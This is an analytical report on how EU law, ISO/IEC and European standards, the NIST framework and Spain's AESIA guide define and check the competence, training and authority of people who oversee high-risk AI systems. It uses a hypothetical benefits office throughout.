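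There is still a real danger that every copy of an AI system could fail at once, but this is at least as good a reason to monitor systems after release as to test them beforehand. The authorities need to notice such a fault quickly and withdraw the system, as they can withdraw a driving licence. Software standards already cover part of this. EN 50716 requires suppliers to be able to trace deployed software to each installation, so that they can correct a critical fault everywhere. Diversity among human supervisors may also protect less than Lohn supposed, because a hundred people with the same training, watching the same display, could easily overlook the same error.

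Cost is no longer a strong objection to the operator route, because an AI system can take thousands of simulated driving tests for less than it costs to examine people on the same scale. It is less clear what a pass would prove, and Lohn's caution on this point still seems right. An examiner who sees a human learner stop for a pedestrian in a red coat can safely assume that the learner would stop for one in a blue coat. The examiner can't assume this of a learned system and has to check it, along with a great many similar variations.

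Regulators can combine approaches. Lohn notes that authorities have allowed limited numbers of autonomous vehicles into confined areas to see how they perform, which is similar to giving a learner a provisional licence. Regulators could require in-depth testing of each version, a period of restricted use and continued monitoring. These measures all examine the AI, so if the safety case also depends on a person intervening, somebody has to test that person separately, with the actual system and the time they would have in practice.

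## Competence, literacy and authority in AI law and management standards

Neither the EU AI Act nor the main management standards for AI require anyone to test a supervisor in that way. They use more general terms, chiefly competence, AI literacy, training and authority. These are easy to confuse, so a firm that has provided one may believe it has provided the rest.

### Five things a supervisor can have or lack

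Competence is the ability to achieve intended results, and a qualification documents that ability for a defined job. AI literacy is more general. Article 3(56) of the AI Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. Training is an activity that may or may not make someone competent. Authority is the recognised power to disregard, override or stop a system without someone else's permission.

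Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI system to recommend stopping payments to people who no longer seem eligible. One caseworker has handled such files for twenty years and quickly spots a recommendation that relies on an outdated address. She is competent to review the recommendations, although she has had no training on the system and couldn't explain what machine learning is. A recent graduate can explain machine learning and its usual risks but doesn't know the benefit rules, so he has literacy without competence. A third employee attended the supplier's two-day course, forgot most of it and now approves everything. A fourth passed a practical examination on the system three years ago and still holds the certificate, but the supplier has since replaced the model and she can't interpret the new one. Their manager has never looked at the system's output but is the only person allowed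 to switch it off.

The office could truthfully report that it has competent, literate, trained and qualified staff, and someone with authority, even though none of them could both recognise a run of wrong recommendations and stop it. Supervision works only if one person has both competence and authority, or if the competent person can reach the one with authority before the harm occurs.

### What the provider has to make possible

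The AI Act divides responsibility for the overseer between the provider and the deployer. The provider's part is mainly in Article 14(4). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as amended to 27 July 2026, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that overseers can do the following:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
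- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

This is the closest the Act comes to a job description for an overseer, but the supplier only has to enable the overseer, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". The supplier of the benefits system could help caseworkers interpret a recommendation by showing which facts in the file led to it. Article 14(4) does not make the supplier responsible for whether a particular caseworker interprets it correctly.

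The provision on automation bias is unusual because it concerns a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly, and doubt that authorities can easily enforce the awareness requirement. An inspector can check whether the screen displays a warning about over-reliance, but can hardly check whether a caseworker still has it in mind hours later. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act's focus on providers, because a system's design and its context of use both contribute to the bias. The deployer controls much of that context. If the benefits office expects each caseworker to clear 200 recommendations a day, the supplier's warning is unlikely to make much difference.

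Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures, any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. Where applicable, they must include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

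Some of this information is very useful to an overseer. For example, if caseworkers learn from the instructions that the benefits system wrongly flags self-employed people twice as often as employees, they know which files need a closer look. But the list does not include the competence an overseer needs. Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to addressing competence because it requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer and, where appropriate, to provide training. Providers could use this analysis to list what overseers should be able to do, though less careful ones might assume that overseers are already capable.

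### What the deployer has to arrange

Article 26(2), a single sentence, sets out the deployer's main duty towards overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14(5) uses much of the same wording for the people who verify biometric identifications. The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support.

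The list names competence and training separately, so a deployer probably needs to show both, even though neither term is defined. The experienced caseworker who already reviews the system's recommendations well would still need some training on it, and the employee who attended the course would still need to become competent. Management standards are more flexible because they let an organisation base competence on education, training or experience.

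Authority in Article 26(2) complements the override and stop functions in Article 14(4). The provider has to supply these functions, and the deployer has to allow the overseer to use them. A caseworker who needs a manager's signature to reject a recommendation lacks this authority, however good the interface is. "Support" is the vaguest of the four requirements in Article 26(2). A sensible reading would include enough time, access to the underlying files, technical help and some protection for employees who override the system more often than their colleagues.

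The deployer must also monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. This duty falls on the organisation, so the benefits office could comply by having caseworkers report to the manager, as long as their reports lead to a quick decision.

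The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for infringing Article 26, with the higher limit applying to large companies. A firm could therefore face a substantial fine for failing to provide "necessary competence", even if it had no guidance on how much competence was necessary.

### The July 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the general duty on AI literacy and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The literacy duty, in Article 4, covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. The original wording, quoted in Whittaker's *AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf.

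Under the new Article 4, firms have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The European Union added that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, strict obligations did not suit all types of firms and created an additional burden, particularly for smaller ones, but literacy remains a strategic priority.

Some descriptions of the new duty differ slightly from the enacted wording. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, for example, describes it as supporting the development of "a sufficient level" of literacy, but the word "sufficient" no longer appears in Article 4. Though vague, the word gave an authority grounds to argue that a firm had done too little for its staff. An authority can now object mainly to the measures themselves, for instance if a firm took none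 or ignored the context in which its staff use AI.

The change may be modest in practice because the old duty was fairly weak. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, stated that firms needed no certificate and did not have to measure what employees knew, but it warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough.

The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, to recommend common objectives. The recitals mention two frameworks that the Commission and member states could draw on, one on citizens' digital skills and another on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. These may be good sources for a general course, but they are unlikely to help much in deciding what the overseer of a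 benefits system has to know.

The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy applies only to Article 4. The amendment left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged, so a deployer cannot use the new Article 4 to excuse an incompetent overseer. Recital 91 of the original Act describes the necessary competence of overseers as including "an adequate level of AI literacy". Firms therefore need not guarantee a particular level of literacy for their staff in general, but should ensure an adequate level for the people they assign to oversight.

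#### When the duties apply

Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The European Union attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

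Some overseers may remain outside the rules for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. The recitals extend this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A bank could apparently install another copy of an old credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26(2), if the supplier had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the benefits office could not rely on the exemption indefinitely.

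The amendment also leaves a gap for machinery. It removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one, and requires the Commission to add corresponding health and safety requirements to the EU's machinery regulation. The provisions the Commission must reflect there include Article 14, on human oversight by design, but not Article 26, which includes the duty to assign a competent person to oversee the system. Manufacturers will therefore have to make these machines possible to oversee, but the AI Act's duty to assign someone competent to do so will not carry over. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train workers who use equipment, but it was not written with the supervision of learning systems in mind.

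#### Guidance still to come

Commission guidelines could eventually make "necessary competence" more precise. The Commission already had to publish guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the amendment adds Article 26 to the provisions they must cover (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The draft guidelines published in May 2026 dealt only with whether a system is high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026).

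The other change requires the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. The request must cover the part of the Act that contains Article 26. This could lead to a European standard on the competence of overseers, at least in product sectors such as medical devices, although the new text does not specifically require one.

### ISO/IEC 42001

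A firm that wants to organise staff competence before the legal deadlines can use ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI, so both the benefits office and its supplier could adopt it.

Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence is needed by people who work under its control and affect its AI performance. It must then ensure that they are competent on the basis of appropriate education, training or experience. Where they fall short, it must take action, such as training or hiring, and evaluate whether the action worked. It must also keep documented evidence of competence.

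A separate control on human resources requires the organisation to document the people it uses across the AI system's life cycle, including in operation, and their competences. The guidance for that control lists human oversight roles as an example, along with data scientists and specialists in safety, security and privacy. Guidance on responsible use suggests having human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions, and recommends training them on the system's instructions. The guidance is not mandatory, and an organisation can leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

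Suppose the benefits office decides that its caseworkers must know benefit law and take a two-hour course, and it keeps the attendance lists. An auditor can object if the lists are missing or if the office never checked whether the course had any effect. The auditor would find it much harder to object that two hours is too short, because under the standard the organisation decides what competence is necessary.

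The duty to evaluate effectiveness is the most promising part of the clause. An office that took it seriously would test caseworkers before and after the course by inserting recommendations it knew to be wrong and counting how many they caught. But an office could also claim to have evaluated the course by asking participants whether they found it useful.

### EN 18286 and the provider's staff

The European standard on quality management, EN 18286, has more legal weight than ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission cited it in the *Official Journal* in October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), includes a competence clause, but the final text may differ because CEN and CENELEC adopted it nine months later.

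Clause 7.2 of the draft begins much like its ISO counterpart. The provider must determine which competences people need to do work under its control that affects its quality objectives. It must ensure that they are competent, fill any gaps, evaluate the results and keep evidence. The draft adds that the provider must document its processes for establishing and validating competences, training staff, supervising them and keeping them aware of their duties. It does not specify a validation method, so a written test, an interview or a manager's opinion might all qualify.

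The clause also requires the provider as a whole to have access to people who understand the system's intended purpose and the applicable law, including legal requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider may employ these people or consult outsiders.

The last part is more specific than anything in clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. The provider has to evaluate how certain factors influence the competence it needs:

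- what the system is for, and how people could foreseeably misuse it
- the nature of the technology and the data
- how the purpose and possible misuse relate to the system's risks, including significant effects on the people concerned
- how usable and accessible the system is for different users, including people with disabilities

The supplier of the benefits system might conclude from this that its developers need to understand what happens to a family when the city wrongly stops a payment. The caseworkers at the benefits office are best placed to prevent that mistake, but they work under the city's control. Clause 7.2 does not cover them, because all its duties fall on the provider and concern the provider's own needs.

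An exception could arise if the city developed the system itself, because it would then be both provider and deployer, and the caseworkers would be the provider's personnel. The clause would cover them if their work affected the city's quality objectives, which the draft defines as measurable goals for meeting regulatory requirements throughout the system's life cycle. Reviewing the system's recommendations probably does affect such goals. Whether the standard covers a caseworker could therefore depend on who built the software, even if the job is the same.

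Clause 7.2 has limited legal effect even for the provider's staff. An annex to the draft lists the clauses that give a presumption of conformity with particular provisions of the AI Act. The list includes the clause on resources, which mentions "human resources and their competences", but omits clause 7.2. Article 26 is not among the provisions listed, as one would expect of a standard for providers.

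The standard can still help overseers indirectly. The draft requires instructions for use that are clear and accessible to the intended deployers, and notes that readers may be professionals without a technical background. Where applicable, the instructions must set out organisational measures for the deployer, which can relate to human oversight. For human oversight itself, the October 2025 draft refers to a companion document, listed as prEN 18229-1, but the draft on human oversight that DIN published in August 2026 is numbered prEN 18229-3.

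### Operator proficiency in the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but it comes closer than the European quality standard to referring directly to the human operator. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns its provisions on operators.

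The framework consists of outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped under functions such as Govern and Map. Govern 2.2 calls for training staff and partners in AI risk management so that they can perform their duties. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate the roles of the people who work with AI systems and oversee them. An organisation that achieved this would have defined separate roles for the caseworker who reviews individual recommendations and the analyst who monitors the system for failure.

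Map 3.4, the main provision on proficiency, calls for organisations to define, assess and document processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency with AI system performance and trustworthiness", along with relevant technical standards and certifications. Map 3.5 calls for them to do the same for human oversight processes.

Read literally, Map 3.4 requires an organisation to assess only its processes for proficiency, which it could do without examining any operators. The optional suggestions in NIST's accompanying playbook support a more demanding reading. They include identifying the skills operators need, developing training on a system's known limitations, and developing certification procedures for operating AI systems within defined contexts of use.

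The last suggestion is very close to a qualification in the strong sense, because it ties the certificate to a system and a context. This would have caught the problem of the employee whose certificate predates the current model, if the office had renewed certificates after each major change. However, the playbook includes no examination, pass mark or renewal period, and an organisation can follow the framework without adopting the suggestion.

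### More detailed rules for auditors and ethicists

Standards bodies write detailed competence requirements for some people who work around AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to set competence criteria for each of its functions, from reviewing applications to auditing clients and deciding on certificates. The body must evaluate people against those criteria and then monitor their performance, including by periodically observing each auditor at work. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for what auditors of AI management systems must know, such as AI concepts and techniques and how clients in a particular sector use them.

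JTC 21's draft prEN 18274 specifies the knowledge and skills expected of professional AI ethicists, who advise organisations on the ethical consequences of AI.

An auditor whose employer has watched them work may check the records of overseers, such as benefits caseworkers, whom nobody has ever watched review a recommendation. There are practical reasons for this difference. Certificates circulate internationally, so buyers need some assurance that auditors in different countries apply the same standard. Auditors also do broadly similar work for each client, while overseeing a benefits system has little in common with overseeing a medical scanner.

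The second reason is weaker than it looks, because auditors also visit settings as different as benefits offices and hospitals. ISO/IEC 42006 handles this variety by combining a common core of competence with knowledge of the client's sector. A committee could do the same for overseers by adding sector knowledge to a common core based on Article 14(4), which applies to all of them.

| Text | Whose competence | Who sets the level | Evidence required |
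|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 as amended | Staff and others who operate or use AI for a firm | Nobody, since the duty requires no specific level | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | Deployer, in practice | None specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Anyone under the organisation's control who affects its AI performance | Organisation | Documented evidence of competence |
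| EN 18286, October 2025 draft | Provider's personnel | Provider | Documented evidence and a documented validation process |
| NIST framework 1.0 | Operators and practitioners | Organisation | Documented processes for proficiency |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | Auditors and other certification staff | Certification body, within set requirements | Initial evaluation, monitoring and observation at work |

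### Is "necessary competence" an empty requirement?

Critics of such wording can argue that a requirement without a level or a test has no content. Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 recommendations a day and catches three of the five that are wrong. Article 26(2) provides no way to decide whether she has the necessary competence. One office might expect its caseworkers to catch all five errors and another only one, and both could claim to comply. ISO and IEC's drafting rules exclude requirements that nobody can verify, so "necessary competence" would probably break them if it appeared by itself in a standard.

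The definition of competence does not solve the problem, because it refers to "intended results". Under Article 14(2), oversight is intended to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This aim has no threshold, so it does not establish how many errors the caseworker may miss. An authority is most likely to decide that after a scandal, when any overseer who missed the fault will look incompetent. This is bad for the people whose benefits the city wrongly stopped and for deployers, who cannot know in advance whether they have done enough.

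The main reply is that only the deployer knows the task. Legislators could not have known how many files a caseworker sees in a day, how long she has for each, which local rules apply or how serious a mistake would be. A single level of competence for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Article 26(3) supports this reply, since it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider indicates. Many other areas of law also rely on open terms, such as "reasonable care", which courts have given a fairly definite meaning over time without a number in the statute.

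An inspector could partly test for "necessary competence" by asking the caseworker to demonstrate the abilities in Article 14(4). She should be able to explain what a recommendation means, name the system's main known weaknesses, reject a recommendation and stop the system. Someone who cannot find the stop button clearly lacks the necessary competence. These checks set a minimum, but they barely test whether she would notice an error among a hundred plausible recommendations, which is the harder part of her job.

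The reply also overstates what the deployer knows. The benefits office knows its files and workload, but the supplier usually knows much more about how the system fails and for whom. The office needs that information to decide which errors its caseworkers must be able to catch. The office also has a financial interest in setting the level low, because training and testing take staff away from their cases. Courts may eventually clarify the term, but the relevant duties do not apply until December 2027, and case law will take years to develop after that.

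The deployer knows the task, so it is reasonable to let it choose the level of competence overseers need, but this does not justify leaving the level unstated. Article 26(2) could have required each deployer to record what its overseers must be able to do, how it tested them and how they performed. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires part of this from organisations that adopt it. With such records, an authority could compare fifty benefits offices and see which had set unusually low thresholds, even if each office chose its own.

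## What the draft standards on human oversight specify

The European standard on human oversight would be an obvious place to require such records. The draft, prEN 18229-3, covers many of the conditions the overseer works under, including the time available to react and the design of the override function, but very little about what the overseer must be able to do. This is partly because the draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. These organisations are mostly providers.

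DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €105.20 but lets anyone read the contents list. The headings and page numbers show which subjects the draft covers and roughly how much space each gets, but not how strict the wording is.

### A separate draft, not yet final

prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and still did in February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In March, the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight and Part 1 only logging. Commentary from early 2026 therefore often discusses the oversight provisions as part of prEN 18229-1.

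The German enquiry on Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026, and the outcome does not appear to be public as of early December. If the draft passes, the 2025 shortcut applies and the committee will leave any comments for the next version. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee is to start preparing that version straight after publication. If the draft fails, the committee has to deal with the objections first.

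The quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its enquiry. ETUC reported that too few countries were in favour and that they represented too small a share of the population. The draft received 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to examine the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard four months later. A country that wants a stricter clause on overseers' competence may therefore have a better chance of getting it into the first edition of Part 3 if the draft of Part 3 fails its enquiry.

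### Risk scenarios and reaction time

The main part of the draft begins by linking oversight to risk management. Its clauses cover identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting oversight measures. A companion draft, prEN 18228, provides methods for judging whether a set of measures reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

Suppose the city's benefits office also uses an AI system that screens claims for fraud every night and puts suspicious payments on hold. One risk scenario is that the system mistakes irregular wages for hidden income and holds a family's rent money. If it places the hold at 2 a.m. and the payment file goes to the bank at 6 a.m., a person has four hours to notice the mistake and release the payment. The office doesn't open until 8 a.m., so its caseworkers can't prevent the harm, however competent they may be and even with full authority.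 The office could solve this by running the screen a day earlier, which would help more than training.

The draft has a separate clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A system that blocks card payments decides in a fraction of a second, and some AI agents also act too fast for anyone to stop them. It is unclear from the heading what the provider has to do instead. One possibility is a built-in limit, such as a maximum number of holds per night. Recital 73 of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for operational constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. The clause would need careful wording, because a provider could otherwise call a design infeasible when it is only inconvenient. For example, nothing technical prevents the benefits office from screening claims a day earlier.

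A further clause covers "overload and conflict". If the fraud screen produces 300 alerts one morning and each takes ten minutes to check, the office has 50 hours of work. Three caseworkers working seven hours each can check 126 alerts. They can either leave the other 174 families waiting or spend about four minutes on each alert and miss more errors. "Conflict" might refer to two alerts that need the same person at once, or to two oversight measures that require opposite actions.

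The last clause in this group covers reviewing oversight assignments. A review would make sense whenever the supplier changes the model or the office loses staff.

### Three kinds of oversight measure

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The benefits office could use any of them for its fraud screen, but each would catch different faults.

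In a retrospective review, a caseworker might take fifty of last month's holds and fifty claims that the screen let through, then check each against its file. Looking at many cases together could show that the screen holds seasonal workers' payments far too often. By then the families in the sample may have missed their rent, so the review mainly protects later claimants. The draft gives retrospective review roughly two pages and each of the other kinds about one.

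With alert-triggered intervention, the caseworker does other work until a notification arrives, for example when the number of holds in one district doubles overnight. This requires less sustained attention, but someone has to decide beforehand what triggers an alert. If the screen slowly becomes harsher on seasonal workers across the whole city, no alert goes off because no district stands out.

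Under continuous monitoring, an employee would watch the holds appear during the run and stop the run if they looked wrong. The EU's data protection supervisor considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). It also demands the most attention, and an employee who has watched 400 uneventful runs may not look closely at the next one.

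Reviewing a sample and watching a live run require different skills, so a single course for everyone who counts as a "designated person" under the draft would probably suit neither job well.

### What the provider can leave to the deployer

Article 14(3) of the AI Act lets providers build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The second option is tempting because writing an instruction costs much less than building a feature. The supplier of the fraud screen could leave out an alert function and instead instruct the office to check every hold within an hour.

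The draft has a clause on the conditions for using such measures and on documenting them, followed by one on "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after other safeguards are applied. The second clause presumably restricts how much of this risk a provider may leave for the deployer's staff to handle. If the limit is firm, this could be one of the most useful provisions for overseers, because a provider could no longer rely on their vigilance as a substitute for safe design.

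The draft standards also cover notifications that the deployer implements. If the benefits office used its own email system to tell caseworkers about new holds, for instance, the supplier would have to explain which events require a message and how quickly it must arrive.

### Testing for automation bias

The AI Act requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The draft standard has a clause on awareness and another on testing, which could make the requirement much easier to check.

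The heading does not specify who takes the test. Because the draft is mainly for providers, the provider probably has to test its interface on a sample of users during development. This is different from testing the caseworkers who will oversee the system at a particular office.

A good test would need a comparison group. The supplier could give two groups of caseworkers the same 200 claims, including 20 that look suspicious but are legitimate. One group would see only the files, and the other would also see the screen's recommendations, which are wrong for those 20. If caseworkers in the first group wrongly hold an average of two of the 20 payments and those in the second wrongly hold eight, the recommendations have caused about six extra mistakes per caseworker. Without the first group, the supplier couldn't tell whether the caseworkers trusted the screen too much or didn't know the rules.

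*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests like these, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different contexts. The supplier's result may also be a poor guide for an office that gives its caseworkers half as much time per claim.

The draft's clause on training material likewise covers only what the provider supplies for designated persons. The deployer still has to give them time to study it and check whether they have learned from it.

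### Four ways to intervene

The draft sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention, which closely match the wording of Article 14(4). Disregarding an output means leaving it out of the decision. For example, a caseworker might see a high fraud score and decide from the file alone. Overriding an output means replacing it, for example by releasing a payment that the fraud screen has marked to be held.

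Reversing an output means undoing something that has already taken effect, and this is often only partly possible. The office can pay the held money on Thursday, but it can't cancel the late fee the landlord charged on Wednesday. A supplier that relies on reversal as a safeguard therefore needs to know how quickly the harm becomes permanent.

The fourth function is moving the system to a safe state. For many machines this means standing still, but it is harder to define for the fraud screen. If a caseworker stops the screen halfway through a run, the office has to decide what to do with the unchecked claims. Paying them all would let some fraud through, and holding them all could leave thousands of families without money. The supplier and the office should settle this in advance, because a caseworker who doesn't know what the stop button does may reasonably hesitate to press it.

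These functions are among the easiest parts of oversight to verify. An inspector can create a test claim, override the hold and check that the payment goes out. This would show that the function works, but not that the caseworker can recognise which holds to override.

### Competence requirements for biometric reviewers

The only clause with "competency requirements" in its heading covers people who manually review matches from remote biometric identification systems. A football club might use such a system to compare the faces of people entering its stadium with photographs of banned fans. A false match could get an innocent visitor turned away or detained.

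According to the European Commission's text, Article 14(5) bars deployers of these systems from acting on an identification unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception could be large, because these fields include some of the most likely users of the technology.

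The draft devotes about two pages to this case, covering technical means of blocking unreviewed identifications, the review process and its interface, the independence of the reviewers, documentation, and competency.

Independence matters because a second reviewer who copies the first adds little. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1 per cent. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because both reviewers see the same pictures and may find the same faces confusing. Hiding the first answer until the second reviewer has decided would prevent copying, but the same faces could still mislead both reviewers.

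The structure of the AI Act probably explains why competency has its own clause only here. Article 14 sets requirements for the system that the provider must meet, and its fifth paragraph requires oversight measures to ensure that biometric reviewers are competent. For other high-risk systems, Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the overseer's competence. A standard written to support Article 14 therefore covers the competence of biometric reviewers but not that of benefits caseworkers, even though a caseworker's mistake can be just as serious.

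Skill at comparing faces is also unusually easy to measure, and psychologists already have standard tests for it. The committee could require a minimum score without inventing a test. It probably has not done so, as the competency clause takes up less than a page.

### Competence in the instructions for use

The draft may deal with overseers' competence elsewhere. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published in February by VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, listed the standard's planned contents while oversight was still in Part 1. The list included "competency requirements for designated individuals of the deployer" among the information for the instructions for use. The August draft has a clause on instructions for use but no subheadings within it, so the requirement may well have been kept after the split.

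If it did, it could matter more than its position at the back of the document suggests. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. The supplier of the fraud screen could specify in those instructions that a caseworker must catch nine out of ten wrong holds in a test before overseeing the system. An authority could then enforce a definite pass mark, which the Act itself doesn't provide, and ask the benefits office for its test results.

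Providers might not use this power well. Demanding requirements make a product harder to sell, so a provider could ask only that overseers be "suitably trained". Another provider might demand more than any normal office can achieve, so that it can blame the deployer when something goes wrong. The standard could limit both problems by requiring providers to justify the level they set with results from their own user tests. VDE's account does not mention such a requirement.

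### The international documents

The international committee, SC 42, has approached oversight through controllability. Its 2024 specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers whether a controller can observe and change a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer.

Transfers need this attention because they can easily leave nobody in charge. If the fraud screen fails during the night and passes the remaining claims to a caseworker, she needs to know which ones it has already checked, and she needs time to find out. If she is at home asleep, no one takes over when the system gives up control. TS 8200 can address this problem for any controller, human or program, but because it is that general, it is unlikely to contain detailed requirements on human competence.

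ISO/IEC 42105, the extension of TS 8200 that deals with human oversight, has a broader scope than the European draft. It applies to all types of organisation and throughout the system's life cycle, according to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Both the benefits office and its supplier could therefore use it. National bodies voted on the text until February 2026, and it was still a draft in May, though it may have been published since. It offers only guidance, so the office could ignore any advice on training without breaching a requirement.

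A newer project, ISO/IEC 25880, could go further. It concerns human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task, and what an organisation has to arrange for this to work. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* states that the document will contain requirements as well as guidance, and will apply to groups that develop, produce or use AI. A requirement (a "shall") about a deployer's staff would therefore fit naturally in it. ISO lists it as a newly registered project, and standards of this kind usually take several years to complete.

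### Spain's interim guide

Until the standards are ready, organisations can use guidance from national authorities. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published one of the more practical examples, a guide to human oversight last revised on 10 December 2025. It developed the guide through a pilot in which companies tried out the AI Act's requirements with official support. The guide is not binding, and the agency planned to update it after the amendment to the Act.

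The guide's best idea is a "forced error mode". The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to find out whether people notice them. In one example, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it.

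This comes close to a performance test for an overseer, and it solves a problem for the deployer. The benefits office may know its own rules very well but lack the technical means to make the fraud screen produce realistic errors, which the supplier can do much more easily.

AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the test easier than the job, because caseworkers who know that some outputs are wrong will probably check more carefully than usual. The office can reduce this effect by mixing a few errors into many correct outputs, though staff will still know that they are being tested.

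The agency also recommends an evaluation after training, with particular attention when a new version changes the data or the model. For the insulin pump, it describes a plan for continuous evaluation. However, the guide does not specify the number of test errors, a pass mark or how often to repeat the evaluation. Its list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare includes manuals on the forced error mode, but no record of how anyone performed in it.

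AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. It is wary of relying on later intervention because some effects on fundamental rights are difficult to reverse. The draft European standard includes retrospective review as one of its three categories of oversight, although it may limit when a provider can rely on it.

A second interim text, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), came out in May. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether users are trained and competent, whether they have authority to override or suspend the system, and whether the organisation analyses the root causes of failures. Whoever completes the checklist must decide what counts as competent.

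### Mostly systems and documents

| Text | Status | Main readers | Provisions on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German enquiry closed October 2026 | Providers | Training material, automation bias, competency of biometric reviewers |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Treats human and other controllers alike |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft as of May 2026 | All organisations | Guidance on human control and monitoring |
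| ISO/IEC 25880 | Early project | Organisations that develop, produce or use AI | Could include requirements for deployers |
| AESIA's guide | Non-binding, December 2025 | Providers and deployers | Forced errors, training with evaluation |

The European draft's clauses on oversight and documentation contain 30 headings at the most detailed level. Only four directly concern what a person knows, notices or can do: two on automation bias, one on training material and one on biometric reviewers' competency. Most of the others concern features of the system or decisions that the provider has to make and document.

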